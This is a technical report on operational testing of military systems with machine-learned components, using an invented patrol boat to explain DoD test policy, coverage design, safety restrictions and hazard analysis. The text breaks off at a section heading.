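# Realistic Operational Testing of Military AI Systems: Keeping Tests Safe and Representative of Use

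## Operational testing and the conflict between safety and realism

In an operational test, the intended users try out a complete military system in realistic conditions to find out whether it does its job. Armed forces hold these tests before they buy a system in quantity or send it to units in the field. Systems that have learned their behaviour from data are harder to test this way because nobody can be sure beforehand what they will do. Testers therefore restrict the test to protect people and equipment, but every restriction makes it less like real use. Most of the public record on this problem comes from the United States, which publishes much of its testing policy, so the rules and offices described below are mainly American.

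### Developmental and operational tests

A system normally goes through developmental tests first, run by or for the developer to find faults and check that the system meets its specification. According to *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, both contractors and government run developmental tests, which give feedback on a design before production begins. Only government runs operational tests, which come before full-rate production.

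A developmental test of a new radar for ships, for example, might measure the distance at which the radar detects a target of known size on a calm day. An operational test would put the radar aboard a ship with an ordinary crew, at night, among fishing boats and under jamming, and would count how often the crew found an intruder in time.

The Department of Defense (called the Department of War in its newer documents) sets the governing policy in *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024). The instruction requires the initial operational test to use the version of the system that units will receive, or a close equivalent, with trained military operators and realistic combat conditions. The manufacturer's employees may take part only to the extent that they would also help run or maintain the system in real operations. An engineer who knows a system's weak points tends to avoid them, so the results would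 partly reflect the engineer's knowledge.

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees these trials from within the Pentagon but is independent of the programmes being tested. By law, the director must approve the operational test plans of every major programme. The director's staff, the operational test office, mostly leave the running of trials to the services' own test agencies, such as the Army Test and Evaluation Command, the Navy's Operational Test and Evaluation Force and their Air Force counterpart. These agencies report to the head of their service, not to the officials buying the system. The Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering oversees developmental testing.

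At the end, testers judge the system's operational effectiveness and operational suitability. Effectiveness is the degree to which a unit equipped with the system can carry out its missions in conditions that are contested (an enemy interferes), congested (other military and civilian systems get in the way) and constrained (regulations limit the available airspace or radio spectrum). The definition covers the whole unit, which matters because even a superb detector can leave the unit worse off if it floods its operators with alarms. Suitability is the degree to which forces can keep the system in satisfactory use in the field, including its reliability, repair, training, logistics and safety. Where enemy fire or the system's own weapons matter, testers also assess survivability and lethality.

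### An example: the patrol boat

An uncrewed patrol boat can serve as an example. The boat and all its numbers are invented, but DOT&E has worked with developers of real autonomous vessels on methods for testing them.

The boat is nine metres long, unarmed, and capable of 30 knots. It patrols a stretch of coastal water, picks out vessels that may be smuggling or scouting a naval harbour, follows them at a distance of 300 metres, and sends pictures and positions to its operators. Its sensors are a radar and a camera that works well by day but poorly at night.

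Two parts of the boat's software use machine learning. A classifier takes the camera images and radar returns, labels each contact as one of a dozen types of vessel, and scores how suspicious it is. A predictor estimates where each vessel will be over the next minute. The developer trained both on examples with known answers, using labelled images for the classifier and recorded vessel tracks for the predictor. The route planning, collision avoidance and engine control are conventional software, with rules written by programmers.

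The users are two sailors, neither an engineer, who watch four boats at once from a station ashore. They can confirm or reject a suspect vessel, order a boat to break off, or steer it themselves by radio. The boat is effective if it helps the naval unit that owns it find and follow more of the right vessels. It is suitable if, among many other things, salt does not block the camera's view within a week and the sailors can learn the job in the time the navy allows.

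### Why learned components strain a test

A learned component is a part of a system whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules written by a programmer. This distinction matters more to testers than the label "AI". The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) treats AI that follows human-written rules as "just software", to which standard software tests apply. In machine learning, a model arrives at a procedure from many examples, with corrections for its wrong outputs. The result is a set of numerical parameters, hundreds of millions of them in some image models, and a single parameter generally has no plain meaning. A tester can read the patrol boat's minimum-distance rule in the code and write a trial to check it, but can't do the same for the classifier's recognition of trawlers, because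 no line of its code defines a trawler.

Nobody can therefore list the component's behaviours in advance. According to the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), such "black box" components lead to "unknown performance in untested scenarios". With rule-written software, testers can use the rules to decide which cases to try. The task "recognise fishing boats" gives them no such guide, so they may not think to try the case that causes a failure, such as a boat with a tarpaulin over its wheelhouse.

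Small changes in conditions can also change an AI system's output, so evaluators can no longer generalise as freely from the conditions they tested to those they did not. A classifier that performs well at noon and after sunset may still fail when the sun is low over the water and the camera faces the glare. By contrast, engineers who have tested a hull in waves of one metre and two metres can usually trust it at one and a half, because the forces on it vary fairly smoothly in between. The Department of Defense guidebook on AI-enabled systems includes this sensitivity among the reasons why comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components.

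If the developer retrains the patrol boat's classifier on new images after the operational test, the navy fields a component that nobody has tested at sea. Even retraining on the same data can produce a different model, because training is partly random. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study for the US Air Force, found no clear line for AI between developmental and operational tests, or between the initial operational test and later ones.

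Older test practice is still useful. The National Academies committee also held that the engineering principles behind earlier Air Force systems apply equally to AI, and the patrol boat's hull, engine and radio need the same trials as ever. Learned components also change at different rates. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) contrasts the narrow systems that the Pentagon has fielded for years, which do one task and stay fixed, with generative models, which do many tasks and change constantly. The patrol boat is of the older, narrow kind. Its learned parts change only when the developer issues a new version, so a tester at least knows when the system has changed.

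### Distribution shift

A component that never changes can still perform worse in service than in testing because the conditions are different. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a system was trained or tested on and the data it receives in use, where "distribution" means how often each kind of situation occurs.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the patrol boat's classifier labels 95 per cent of vessels correctly by day and 60 per cent at night. If the test images contain nine daytime vessels for every one at night, the overall score is 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 60 = 91.5 per cent. But smugglers prefer to travel at night, and if half the vessels in service come then, the same classifier scores only 0.5 × 95 + 0.5 × 60 = 77.5 per cent.

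A tester can correct for that kind of shift by using separate scores for day and night to calculate the score for a new mix. Fog is harder to correct for if no test image contains it, because the tester has no fog score to use. A serious test needs both "in-distribution" examples, which resemble the training data, and "out-of-distribution" examples, which do not.

War produces shifts of both kinds, partly because opponents have strong reasons to cause them. The National Academies committee studied Project Maven, a Pentagon AI programme, in detail. From Maven and other cases, it concluded that forces must retrain models to meet unanticipated and changing conditions.

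### What a safety restriction removes

Suppose the navy sends the patrol boat to sea for its operational test. Range safety staff reasonably worry about a 30-knot boat whose predictor might misjudge a dinghy. They rule out night runs near other traffic, waves above a metre and a half, approaches within 500 metres of any vessel with people aboard, and target boats that turn suddenly towards the patrol boat. These are safety restrictions, meaning conditions, zones, speeds, manoeuvres or opponents that testers exclude because they are too dangerous. Each is sensible on its own, but together they remove the darkness in which the classifier is weakest and the close, sudden encounters in which an error would end in a collision. The 500-metre limit also prevents testers from seeing the boat do its actual job of following crewed vessels at 300 metres.

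Testers exclude a condition because a failure there could hurt someone, but that danger is also the best reason to find out whether the system fails there. By restricting tests for safety, they in effect create a deliberate distribution shift between testing and use.

The cost can be written down. Let *s* be the share of real missions that stay within the conditions the test permits, *p* the failure rate in those conditions, and *e* the failure rate in the excluded ones. The failure rate in service is then

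*s* × *p* + (1 − *s*) × *e*.

More runs under the same restrictions improve the estimate of the failure rate in the permitted conditions, but they give no direct evidence about the rate in the excluded ones. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 80 per cent of patrols stay within the permitted conditions and that the boat fails on 1 per cent of those. Its failure rate in service is then between 0.8 per cent, if it never fails in the excluded conditions, and 20.8 per cent, if it always does. A thousand more runs in daylight and calm water would not narrow that 20-point gap. Neither extreme is likely, and simulation, partial trials or knowledge of the design can narrow the range if they provide evidence about the excluded conditions.

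Factors other than safety also limit realism. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) states that live operational testing of every combat scenario is "simply not feasible", and cites the difficulty of reproducing combat on physical ranges. Unlike a shortage of targets or range time, safety restrictions specifically limit testing of dangerous cases.

Some of these restrictions may also be tighter than necessary. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, recommends in *Safe and Effective* (2025) that the Pentagon adapt its test safety policies to AI-enabled and autonomous systems, since the risk to human life differs from that of crewed systems. This argument applies to the patrol boat itself, because capsizing in a gale would cost the navy only money. It applies much less to the restrictions on traffic and close approach, which protect the fisherman in the boat's path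 and the crew of the safety launch alongside.

Restrictions on a test reduce the risk of harm during it, such as a boat under test ramming a launch, but they can also hide faults that later injure people in service. Harm during a test happens on a known day to people the testers can name, and an inquiry follows. Harm in service may happen years later to strangers, and few people will trace it to a test plan that ruled out night runs. Testers who are accountable only for harm during the test will therefore restrict it too much.

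Cancelling a dangerous trial is itself a decision about safety, because it can leave in place a fault that later injures people. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a night trial among small boats has a one-in-a-thousand chance of injuring someone and a one-in-ten chance of exposing a fault that would otherwise injure one person a year across the fleet. If the navy would repair the fault, skipping the trial avoids 0.001 expected injuries but adds 0.1 for every year the fault stays hidden. This comparison does not settle whether to run the trial. Testers rarely know the chance of exposing such a fault, because the trial is how they would learn about it, and a bystander on a test range has not agreed to take a risk for the sake of future sailors.

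### DoD Manual 5000.101

The main American rules for operational tests of such systems are in the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which took effect on 9 December 2024 together with the general instruction. (Anyone following the references should know that the instruction cites the AI manual as 5000.97, apparently a slip.)

The manual requires programmes and test agencies to evaluate the learned model inside the complete system with its human users, and to keep back test data that the developer never sees. They must assess the consequences of errors, record unexpected behaviour, and support monitoring after fielding, including timely detection of "data drift", the shift in data that occurs once a system is in service. Testers must develop a rationale for the system's performance across the full range of operational conditions, but they must also consider safety when planning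 their use of test facilities. The manual points to simulation for rare and dangerous conditions. It has no rule for trading realism against safety, so the people who write and approve each test plan must make that judgement.

Despite its broader title, the manual covers machine learning with a focus on supervised learning, in which developers train a model on examples with known answers. It has this focus because test procedures are most mature for supervised learning. The manual explicitly excludes reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through trial and error towards a goal; generative AI, which produces content such as text and images; and "other advanced types of AI". The department promises to extend the manual when test procedures for these mature. The current manual covers the patrol boat's classifier and predictor. If the developer replaced the boat's rule-based steering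 with a controller trained by reinforcement learning, the general instruction would still apply to the boat, but the AI manual would not apply to the new controller.

The gap now exists in practice. Kane and Chaudhry report that US Central Command used Anthropic's generative model Claude, through a targeting platform, to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 campaign against Iran. A January 2026 Pentagon strategy requires the department to adopt the most advanced models within 30 days of release.

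No amendment or replacement of the manual had appeared by the summer of 2026. In July it was still on the operational test office (DOT&E) policy page, *DoDI 5000.98 and DoDM Information*. The Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log* showed no change to the parent instruction as of June, though the log does not list the manuals separately. Change is still likely, because DOT&E committed in its March 2026 annual report to "reexamine and overhaul" test policy, guidance and manuals.

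The manual's requirements are also less certain to apply in a given case than their wording suggests. The January strategy set up a Barrier Removal Board, which can waive testing requirements that are not set by statute, and much of the manual is departmental policy rather than statute. The board cannot waive the director's power to approve the operational test plans of major programmes, because that power is statutory. However, the director's office has had to cut staff since May 2025, and Terrill (2026), in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*, reported that it has taken its public reports off its website.

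## Setting out the conditions a test must cover

Testers need a list of the conditions a test should cover before they can tell what a safety restriction has removed from it. They build that list from factors and levels. A factor is a feature of the situation that might change how well the system works, such as the state of the sea. Its levels are the settings testers will use, such as calm, moderate and rough. A combination consists of one level from every factor. For example, it might include a dinghy that turns suddenly, at night, in rough water, with the radio jammed, plus one level of each remaining factor.

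The US Department of Defense's *Test and Evaluation Master Plans and Test and Evaluation Strategies* (2024), the manual for overall test plans, requires programmes to describe each test event's factors, levels and sample size, along with the environment and threats the system will face.

### From a mission to factors and levels

Testers start from the way a unit will use the system. American programmes describe this in an "operational mode summary and mission profile", which sets out the different kinds of use and how often the unit expects each. A tester for the patrol boat would follow one patrol from launch to recovery and ask at each stage what could vary and whether it might matter. These conditions are mostly traffic on the way out of harbour, light and visibility during the search, and the suspect's behaviour once the boat is following one. The tester would also consider the workload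 of the sailors ashore, because a sailor will probably catch fewer mistakes when four boats need attention at once than when only one does.

The result might be these eight factors, invented like the boat itself:

| Factor | First level | Second level | Third level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sea state | calm | moderate | rough |
| Light | day | twilight | night |
| Traffic | sparse | moderate | dense |
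| Target behaviour | steady course | gradual turns | sudden turn towards the boat |
| Communications | clear | intermittent | jammed |
| Visibility | clear | haze | fog |
| Target size | dinghy | fishing boat | coaster |
| Boats needing a sailor's attention | one | two | four |

The outermost levels should reach the edge of expected use. *Test and Evaluation Master Plan (TEMP)*, a Defense Acquisition University guidance page that draws on older policy, calls for tests that stress a system "to at least the limits" of its mission profile, and beyond them for some systems. If the navy plans to use the boat in waves of 2.5 metres, a "rough" level that stops at 1.5 metres leaves the worst seas untested, even though nobody decided to exclude them.

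Levels for a learned component must also reflect differences in what its sensors receive. For example, glare from a low sun needs its own level, or the results for "day" will average performance in good light with performance in glare.

At sea, testers control only some of the factors. They can tell a target boat when to turn, but they have to wait for the waves they need. In older guidance on designing operational tests, DOT&E asked planners to state how they would vary and control each factor at each stage of testing. Testers can at least record the levels of the factors they can't control, and afterwards compare the actual conditions with the planned ones.

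The table omits salt on the camera lens. No later calculation will reveal the omission, because every coverage measure below uses only the factors in the table.

### The mission-based risk assessment

Eight factors at three levels give 3⁸ = 6,561 combinations. Testing them all at two hours a run would keep the boat at sea day and night for a year and a half. Testers therefore have to choose which combinations to run, and the Department of Defense manual requires a mission-based risk assessment to guide the choice. The assessment identifies how the system could fail the unit that depends on it, in which conditions and through whose actions, and its results set the scope of the operational test.

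The assessment covers the mission, the physical environment and the opposing forces, including threats specific to the system's AI components. Assessors have to consider threats both singly and in combination, and the opponent's present and likely future abilities. They may use statistical models, simulations or expert judgement, and they revise the assessment as the system matures and new intelligence arrives. The manual's example uses system-theoretic process analysis, a technique better known from hazard analysis. However, the assessment focuses mainly on mission failure in service, whereas a test hazard analysis deals with harm during the trial.

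For the patrol boat, an assessor might compare two failures. In the first, the boat loses a suspect among fishing vessels at night. The mission fails, and a smuggler can cause this deliberately by steering toward the fishing fleet. In the second, the classifier mistakes a coastal cargo ship for a ferry in haze, and a sailor corrects the label a minute later. The first failure deserves far more of the sea time, which means more runs that combine dense traffic, darkness and evasive targets. The assessor would also list an AI-specific threat, in which a crew hangs nets and floats over a fast boat so that the classifier labels it a trawler.

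A companion exercise, the risk-based level of test assessment, determines how much independent testing the system needs and how much data testers can reuse from earlier trials. The amount they can reuse depends partly on how closely those trials resembled operations. If the developer ran the boat on an empty lake, the navy might reuse the engine data, but it would learn nothing about how the boat handles traffic.

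Risk assessment directs effort towards the failures that assessors can imagine, but learned components also fail in ways nobody imagined. Some of the runs should therefore be spread evenly over the listed conditions, whether or not anyone expects trouble there.

### Covering arrays

If testers start from an easy baseline and change one factor at a time, no run combines two departures from the baseline. For the boat, this design takes 17 runs, one for the baseline and one for each of the two alternatives for each of the eight factors. The testers would see the boat at night and in dense traffic in separate runs, but never in dense traffic at night.

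The 17 runs cover only 140 of the boat's 252 possible pairs of settings. There are 28 ways to choose two of the eight factors, and each choice gives nine pairs because each factor has three levels. In a 2012 course, DOT&E taught its staff to change factors and levels strategically across a system's operating range, an approach statisticians call design of experiments.

Combinatorial testing does this by choosing runs so that every pair of settings occurs together at least once. The resulting list of runs is a covering array. NIST, the US standards institute, gives a small example with four factors at two levels each, which have 16 combinations. Five runs are enough to cover all their pairs. Here is the same array with conditions from the patrol boat, cut down to two levels:

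| Run | Light | Sea | Traffic | Radio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | day | calm | sparse | clear |
| 2 | day | rough | dense | jammed |
| 3 | night | calm | dense | jammed |
| 4 | night | rough | sparse | jammed |
| 5 | night | rough | dense | clear |

Any two columns together contain all four pairs of settings. For light and traffic, for example, run 1 has day with sparse, run 2 day with dense, run 3 night with dense and run 4 night with sparse. This design needs fewer runs because each run tests six pairs at once.

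The five runs contain only 20 of the 32 possible triples of settings, and none combines night, rough water, dense traffic and jamming. A covering array doesn't take into account which combinations are dangerous, so testers must add those by hand from the risk assessment.

For the full boat, with eight factors at three levels, each run covers 28 pairs. Nine runs would cover all 252 pairs if none occurred twice, but with eight factors some repetition is unavoidable. *Covering and radius-covering arrays* (Colbourn, Kéri and colleagues, 2010) gives 13 runs as the best known size for this case, and *On the Structure of Small Strength-2 Covering Arrays* (Kokkala, Meagher and colleagues, 2019) lists 13 among the sizes shown to be the smallest possible. So 13 well-chosen runs cover all 252 pairs, while 17 runs that changed one factor at a time covered 140. The reduction is greater for larger systems.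 Bryce, Lei and colleagues cite a system with 20 factors at five levels, which has about 95 trillion combinations but needs as few as 45 runs to cover its pairs.

An array's strength is the number of factors it covers jointly. An array that covers every pair of settings has strength two, and one that covers every triple has strength three. The boat has 1,512 triples of settings. In 2010, the smallest known array that covered them all had 42 runs, and a proof showed that at least 36 were needed.

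### How many factors combine in a failure

Covering pairs or triples of factors makes sense only if failures depend on few factors at a time. For ordinary software, there is evidence that they do. According to a NIST summary last updated in 2008, empirical studies show that covering every combination of values for each set of six factors is enough to find all errors in most software packages. Six is an upper limit, and the finding does not show what share of errors pairs or triples alone would find.

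A plausible reason is the way programmers make mistakes. The boat's collision avoidance might contain one rule for a lost radio link and another for a target that turns suddenly, and the program might crash only when both apply. Any run with a jammed radio and a suddenly turning target would then trigger the fault, whatever the sea or the light, so one run per pair of conditions is enough to find faults of this kind.

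Combinatorial testing is appealing for learned components, whose workings nobody can read. Bryce and colleagues note that it requires no knowledge of how a program works, only a list of its inputs and their possible values. The Department of Defense's AI test manual, 5000.101, lists it among the techniques testers should use.

But the classifier's answer depends on many thousands of pixel values at once, none of which appears in the tester's table, and it has no rule for "night" or "dense traffic". The Department of Defense guidebook on AI-enabled systems also lists this high dimensionality as an obstacle to comprehensive testing. A failure may require a particular combination of hull colour, wave and angle of light, and the factors in the table may only affect how likely that combination is.

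One successful run therefore doesn't show that the classifier is reliable under a given pair of conditions. Suppose it fails in one out of five encounters at night in dense traffic (an invented rate). A single run with one encounter then has an 80 per cent chance of going well, after which that pair is marked as tested in the covering array. A learned component needs repeated runs with varied targets and backgrounds, and the number of repeats has to be determined statistically, not from the array.

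NIST's ceiling of six factors therefore remains a reasonable guide for the boat's route planning and engine control, but testers have no good reason to apply it to the classifier or the predictor. For these, a covering array is best used to record which combinations of conditions testers have tried, and it is weak evidence that there are no failures.

That record can include images as well as sea runs, and images are much cheaper. The AI manual suggests judging whether a dataset is sufficient by comparing the interactions of features in it with those in the operational environment. The navy could label each image in its independent test dataset by light, traffic, sea state and visibility, and count the pairs and triples of conditions that occur. The tester could then find missing combinations, such as dense traffic at twilight, before any sea run. A NIST report provides measures for this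 that work on any set of tests, including those not designed as covering arrays. The operational test office has also sponsored research on data coverage, called Coverage of Data Explorer, which appears in the Acquisition Innovation Research Center's *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation for AI/ML, Autonomous, and Evolving Systems* (2024).

### How a coverage score can hide a restriction

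Suppose the test range now adds one rule, that the patrol boat may face dense traffic only in calm seas and by day. The rule removes four pairs of settings, which are dense traffic with each of moderate seas, rough seas, twilight and night. That is 1.6 per cent of the 252 pairs, which looks negligible.

Yet each of those pairs rules out many combinations. Once two factors are fixed, the other six can still take 3⁶ = 729 settings. Four times 729 is 2,916, but this counts twice the 972 combinations in which both the sea and the light break the rule. The rule therefore removes 2,916 − 972 = 1,944 of the 6,561 combinations, or about 30 per cent.

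A direct count gives the same answer. Dense traffic occurs in 2,187 combinations, a third of the total, and only one in nine of those has both calm seas and daylight.

The loss grows steadily as testers look at more factors together. The sizes in the following table come from Colbourn and colleagues and are for a test without restrictions. The last column follows from the range's rule.

| Factors taken together | Sets of settings to cover | Smallest test known in 2010 | Sets removed by the rule |
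|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 252 | 13 runs | 4 (1.6%) |
| 3 | 1,512 | 42 runs | 68 (4.5%) |
| 4 | 5,670 | 141 runs | 480 (8.5%) |
| 6 | 20,412 | 1,152 runs | 3,780 (18.5%) |
| 8 | 6,561 | 6,561 runs | 1,944 (29.6%) |

The missing 30 per cent also includes the combinations with the highest risk of collision, in which many boats are close together in the dark, on water rough enough to hide a dinghy between waves. A test plan that covered every pair the range allows could report 98.4 per cent coverage, or 100 per cent if its author counted only the permitted pairs.

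Even the 30 per cent figure could mislead, because it treats all combinations as equally common. Suppose dense traffic occurs on 40 per cent of real patrols, and only a tenth of those are in calm seas by day. The rule then excludes 36 per cent of the boat's patrols. Testers can weight each combination by its frequency in the mission profile to get the figure that matters for the failure rate in service.

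Testers can also choose a score that shows the gap. If the risk assessment ranks traffic, light, sea state and target behaviour as the most dangerous factors, the testers can list all 81 combinations of those four and report how many they ran. The range's rule removes 24, which leaves 57. Readers are more likely to ask about the missing combinations if the report says "57 of 81" than if it says "98.4 per cent of pairs".

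The rule also affects the permitted part of the test. If testers simply delete the forbidden runs from a 13-run array, they may lose permitted pairs, because a run in dense traffic and rough seas also covers up to 27 other pairs, some of which may appear in no other run. They need to design a new array that accounts for the prohibition. Mathematicians study this problem as covering arrays with forbidden pairs, and Kokkala and colleagues mention a case in which the best array must use some settings more often than others because of the prohibitions. On the boat, all the dense-traffic runs would take place in calm daylight, so a good result for "dense traffic" would apply only to its easiest form.

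### A register of safety restrictions

Since no single score shows what safety has removed, testers need to list the restrictions one by one. The Department of Defense manual already asks test plans to discuss limitations, quantify them where possible, and offer a mitigation for each, with the resources it would take. A register is a practical way to do this. Each entry states the condition removed, the reason, the failure that the restriction could hide, and the evidence that will stand in for the missing trial. For the patrol boat, with the range's rule and two of the restrictions from its original test plan, it might begin like this:

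| Condition removed | Reason | Failure it could hide | Substitute evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense traffic outside calm seas and daylight | Collision with crewed boats | Classifier misses a dinghy among waves; predictor confuses two vessels' tracks | Night recordings from a crewed boat in the same waters, replayed through the software; simulated encounters |
| Approach within 500 metres of crewed vessels | Injury to the target's crew | Boat loses its target, or closes too fast, at its working distance of 300 metres | Runs at 300 metres behind a remotely controlled target |
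| Sudden turns towards the boat | Injury to the target's crew | Predictor reacts too late to avoid a collision | Remotely controlled target in daylight; none yet at night |

The third column takes the most thought. An entry such as "Predictor reacts too late" gives engineers a specific fault to look for by other means and lets a commander judge how much the gap matters. "Reduced realism" is too vague to help, because it would be true of every row. If the testers can't name any failure that a restriction might hide, either the restriction has little effect on the test or they don't understand the system well enough, and they should find out which.

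The last column should state what the substitute can and cannot test. Replayed recordings can test whether the classifier detects a dinghy at night, but they can't show how an encounter would end, because the recorded vessels don't respond to the boat. If there is no substitute, the entry should read "none", because a blank or a vague promise of future analysis tends to stay in the table until the final report, after the range booking has ended.

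Testers should open an entry for each restriction on the day they accept it, while they still remember the reason, and list the pairs and combinations of conditions and the share of patrols that the restriction removes from the test. They should do the same for restrictions that were never in the plan. If the safety officer calls off two night runs because the wind has risen, the test has lost rough seas at night, just as it would have if the range had forbidden them, but the plan on file will still show both runs.

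## Assessing the dangers of a live test

Most safety restrictions come from a test safety review held before the trial. The test team lists what could go wrong, rates each danger and chooses ways to control it. A named official then accepts or refuses the remaining risk. The *412th Test Wing Test Safety Handbook* (Demsher, 2025) describes the review at Edwards Air Force Base in California. The handbook is mainly for developmental tests of aircraft, but the same steps work for an operational test of a boat.

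### Listing the hazards

A hazard is a condition that could lead to a mishap, which is an event that causes death, injury or damage. For example, the patrol boat running out of control near the crewed launch that supports the test is a hazard, and a collision between them would be a mishap.

Testers at Edwards list the hazards that a test creates or makes worse. Birds can hit any aircraft, so they leave bird strikes off the list unless the test makes them more likely. A new system has no ordinary operations to compare with, so the testers also list the hazards of the system's first tests.

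Each serious hazard gets its own test hazard analysis. For the runaway boat, it might look like this:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | Boat under way and out of control near the crewed launch |
| Causes | Radio failure; software crash; predictor misjudges the launch's path |
| Effect | Collision, with death or injury aboard the launch |
| Controls | The coxswain shall keep the launch behind the breakwater during every run; the range officer shall test the remote engine stop before every run |
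| If it happens anyway | The range officer stops the boat's engine and orders every other boat to stop |

The controls in the table are orders that name the person responsible. Demsher advises against phrases such as "if able", which let the crew skip the precaution.

A learned component makes the causes hard to list, because nobody knows all the ways it can behave. System-theoretic process analysis partly avoids this problem by starting from the system's commands, so the analyst does not need to know why the learned component might cause a particular command. The analyst takes a command, such as a hard turn to port, and asks when it would be dangerous to give it, withhold it, give it at the wrong moment or hold it too long. The turn may be right when a dinghy crosses ahead but disastrous when the launch is to port.

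Bowers and Thomas (2024) report in *STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft* that they applied the method before a July 2023 flight test in which agents trained by reinforcement learning flew the XQ-58A, a large uncrewed aircraft.

Even a careful analyst will miss some causes. The Range Commanders Council's *Range Safety Criteria for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2018), guidance for American military test ranges, therefore calls for testers of immature aircraft to plan for unidentified hazards too, by listing the dangerous outcomes and checking whether each has an adequate barrier. For the patrol boat, one dangerous outcome is reaching the shipping lane, so something has to stop the boat before it gets there, whatever the cause.

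### Rating severity and probability

The usual ratings come from the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), a standard better known as MIL-STD-882E. Assessors choose a severity and a probability, and the two together give a risk level. The table shortens the standard's definitions of severity:

| Probability | Catastrophic: a death, or a loss of $10 million or more | Critical: permanent partial disability, or $1–10 million | Marginal: lost working days, or $100,000–1 million | Negligible: anything less |
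|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

Under the standard, a hazard that could kill someone carries a risk rating of at least "medium" unless the team eliminates it, and training and warnings do not count as elimination.

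Ratings from different organisations are hard to compare. Edwards uses its own table and rates risks after accounting for controls, while some other organisations rate them before. Demsher also warns that two organisations may use the same word for different probabilities.

### Why the probabilities are weak for learned components

The standard prefers probabilities based on representative data, such as the failure record of an engine. According to Demsher, test programmes can rarely calculate meaningful probabilities because their systems are new, complex and unproven. Reviewers therefore rely mostly on verbal definitions. "Occasional" means likely to occur sometime in the life of an item, and "remote" means unlikely but possible. Reviewers could reasonably disagree about which applies to the runaway patrol boat, and the choice determines whether the risk of a fatal collision is rated "high"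 or "serious".

Under the Department of Defense standard, assessors classify software by combining the severity of the possible mishap with the degree of control the software has. They cannot rely on severity and probability alone because, according to the standard, the failure probability of a single software function is "difficult at best" to determine and cannot be based on historical data. The classification determines how thoroughly the programme must examine the software. At the highest level of scrutiny, engineers must analyse the software's requirements, architecture, design and code, and carry out in-depth safety tests. If they omit any of this work, the programme must record the software's contribution to the risk as high, and its manager must either pay for the missing work or seek formal acceptance of a high risk.

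The patrol boat's predictor probably belongs at the top level. It feeds the collision avoidance system, an error could kill someone, and at 30 knots a sailor ashore may have no time to step in. But analysing its code would reveal little, because its behaviour depends on its parameters. Recording the risk as high until other evidence justifies a lower rating would be more honest than declaring the code analysis complete.

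Past runs are less useful for estimating how often a learned component will fail than they would be for an engine, because the component's results carry over less reliably to new conditions. Failures may also cluster, since glare that confuses the component once will probably confuse it again the same evening. Because the probability of losing control is so uncertain, the most dependable safeguards are those that protect people even if that probability is much higher than the team thought.

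### Choosing controls that keep the test realistic

The standard ranks controls from most to least effective: designing out the hazard, changing the design to reduce it, adding engineered safety devices, adding warning devices, and finally using signs, procedures, training and protective equipment. For hazards that could kill or seriously injure someone, the team should avoid relying on the last group alone.

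This order leaves out realism. In a test, the surest way to remove a hazard is often to drop the dangerous run, and the Edwards handbook lists that as an option if the risk is unacceptable. When testers choose between controls, they should also try to change who is exposed to the danger before they change the conditions the system faces.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the patrol boat has a 2 per cent chance of losing control on each run, and that a stray boat has a 10 per cent chance of hitting the crewed launch. The chance of a collision is then 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.002 per run. Over 40 independent runs, the chance of at least one collision is

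1 − (1 − 0.002)⁴⁰ ≈ 7.7 per cent.

If the launch waits behind the breakwater, and the chance that a stray boat hits it falls from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, the total falls to about 0.8 per cent. The test loses no realism, and the radar picture becomes slightly more realistic, because smugglers do not have a safety launch following them. Observers lose their close view, but cameras on the boat can replace most of it.

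Halving the number of runs would only reduce the risk to 3.9 per cent, and the navy would lose half its evidence. Moving the launch also helps if the team has badly underestimated the danger. If the true chance of losing control is 6 per cent per run, the risk over 40 runs is about 21 per cent with the launch nearby and 2.4 per cent with it behind the breakwater.

Moving the fishing boats and dinghies away would change the test, because they are part of the traffic the boat being tested must handle. Remotely controlled targets can replace them in some runs.

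### Exclusion zones and remote stops

An exclusion zone is an area that people must stay out of during a run. Its size depends on how far the system can travel before someone stops it. At 30 knots the patrol boat covers about 15 metres a second. If the range officer takes five seconds to react and the boat then coasts for 100 metres (both figures invented), it travels nearly 180 metres after the fault. A zone based on that distance is large enough only if the stop works. If the stop fails, the boat covers 800 metres in under a minute and carries on until something else stops it or its fuel runs out. Limiting the fuel on board is an easy extra control for short runs.

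A remote stop should have its own radio receiver and cut the engine directly, without going through the boat's main computer. Otherwise, a fault that sends the boat out of control could also disable the stop. Many remote stops also cut the engine when they lose their signal. This is a sensible precaution, but if testers jam the boat's radio, it would end the run before they could see how the boat behaves without contact with its operators. They can avoid this by putting the stop on a frequency outside the jammed band.

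An aircraft can't stop where it is, so a flight termination system brings it down inside the range on command, for example by cutting the engine or forcing it into a dive. Edwards may not require one if the aircraft's hazard footprint, the area a failure could endanger, always stays within the range's land boundaries and clear of people and valuable equipment. The safety review also covers what the aircraft will do if it loses its radio link. Under the council's criteria, an automatic "fly home" routine must keep it over unpopulated ground.

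The council offers ranges two main ways to protect the public. They can contain the aircraft within an unpopulated area or show that expected casualties are below one per million flight hours. An aircraft that crashes once every 1,000 hours would meet the second criterion only if fewer than one crash in 1,000 hurt somebody. For an aircraft with a learned controller, nobody may know the crash rate. Containment is then the better choice because it relies mainly on the fence and the termination system, whose reliability testers can check separately. Run time assurance, in which a simpler monitor overrides the learned controller near a safety limit, can stop some failures earlier.

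### Accepting the remaining risk

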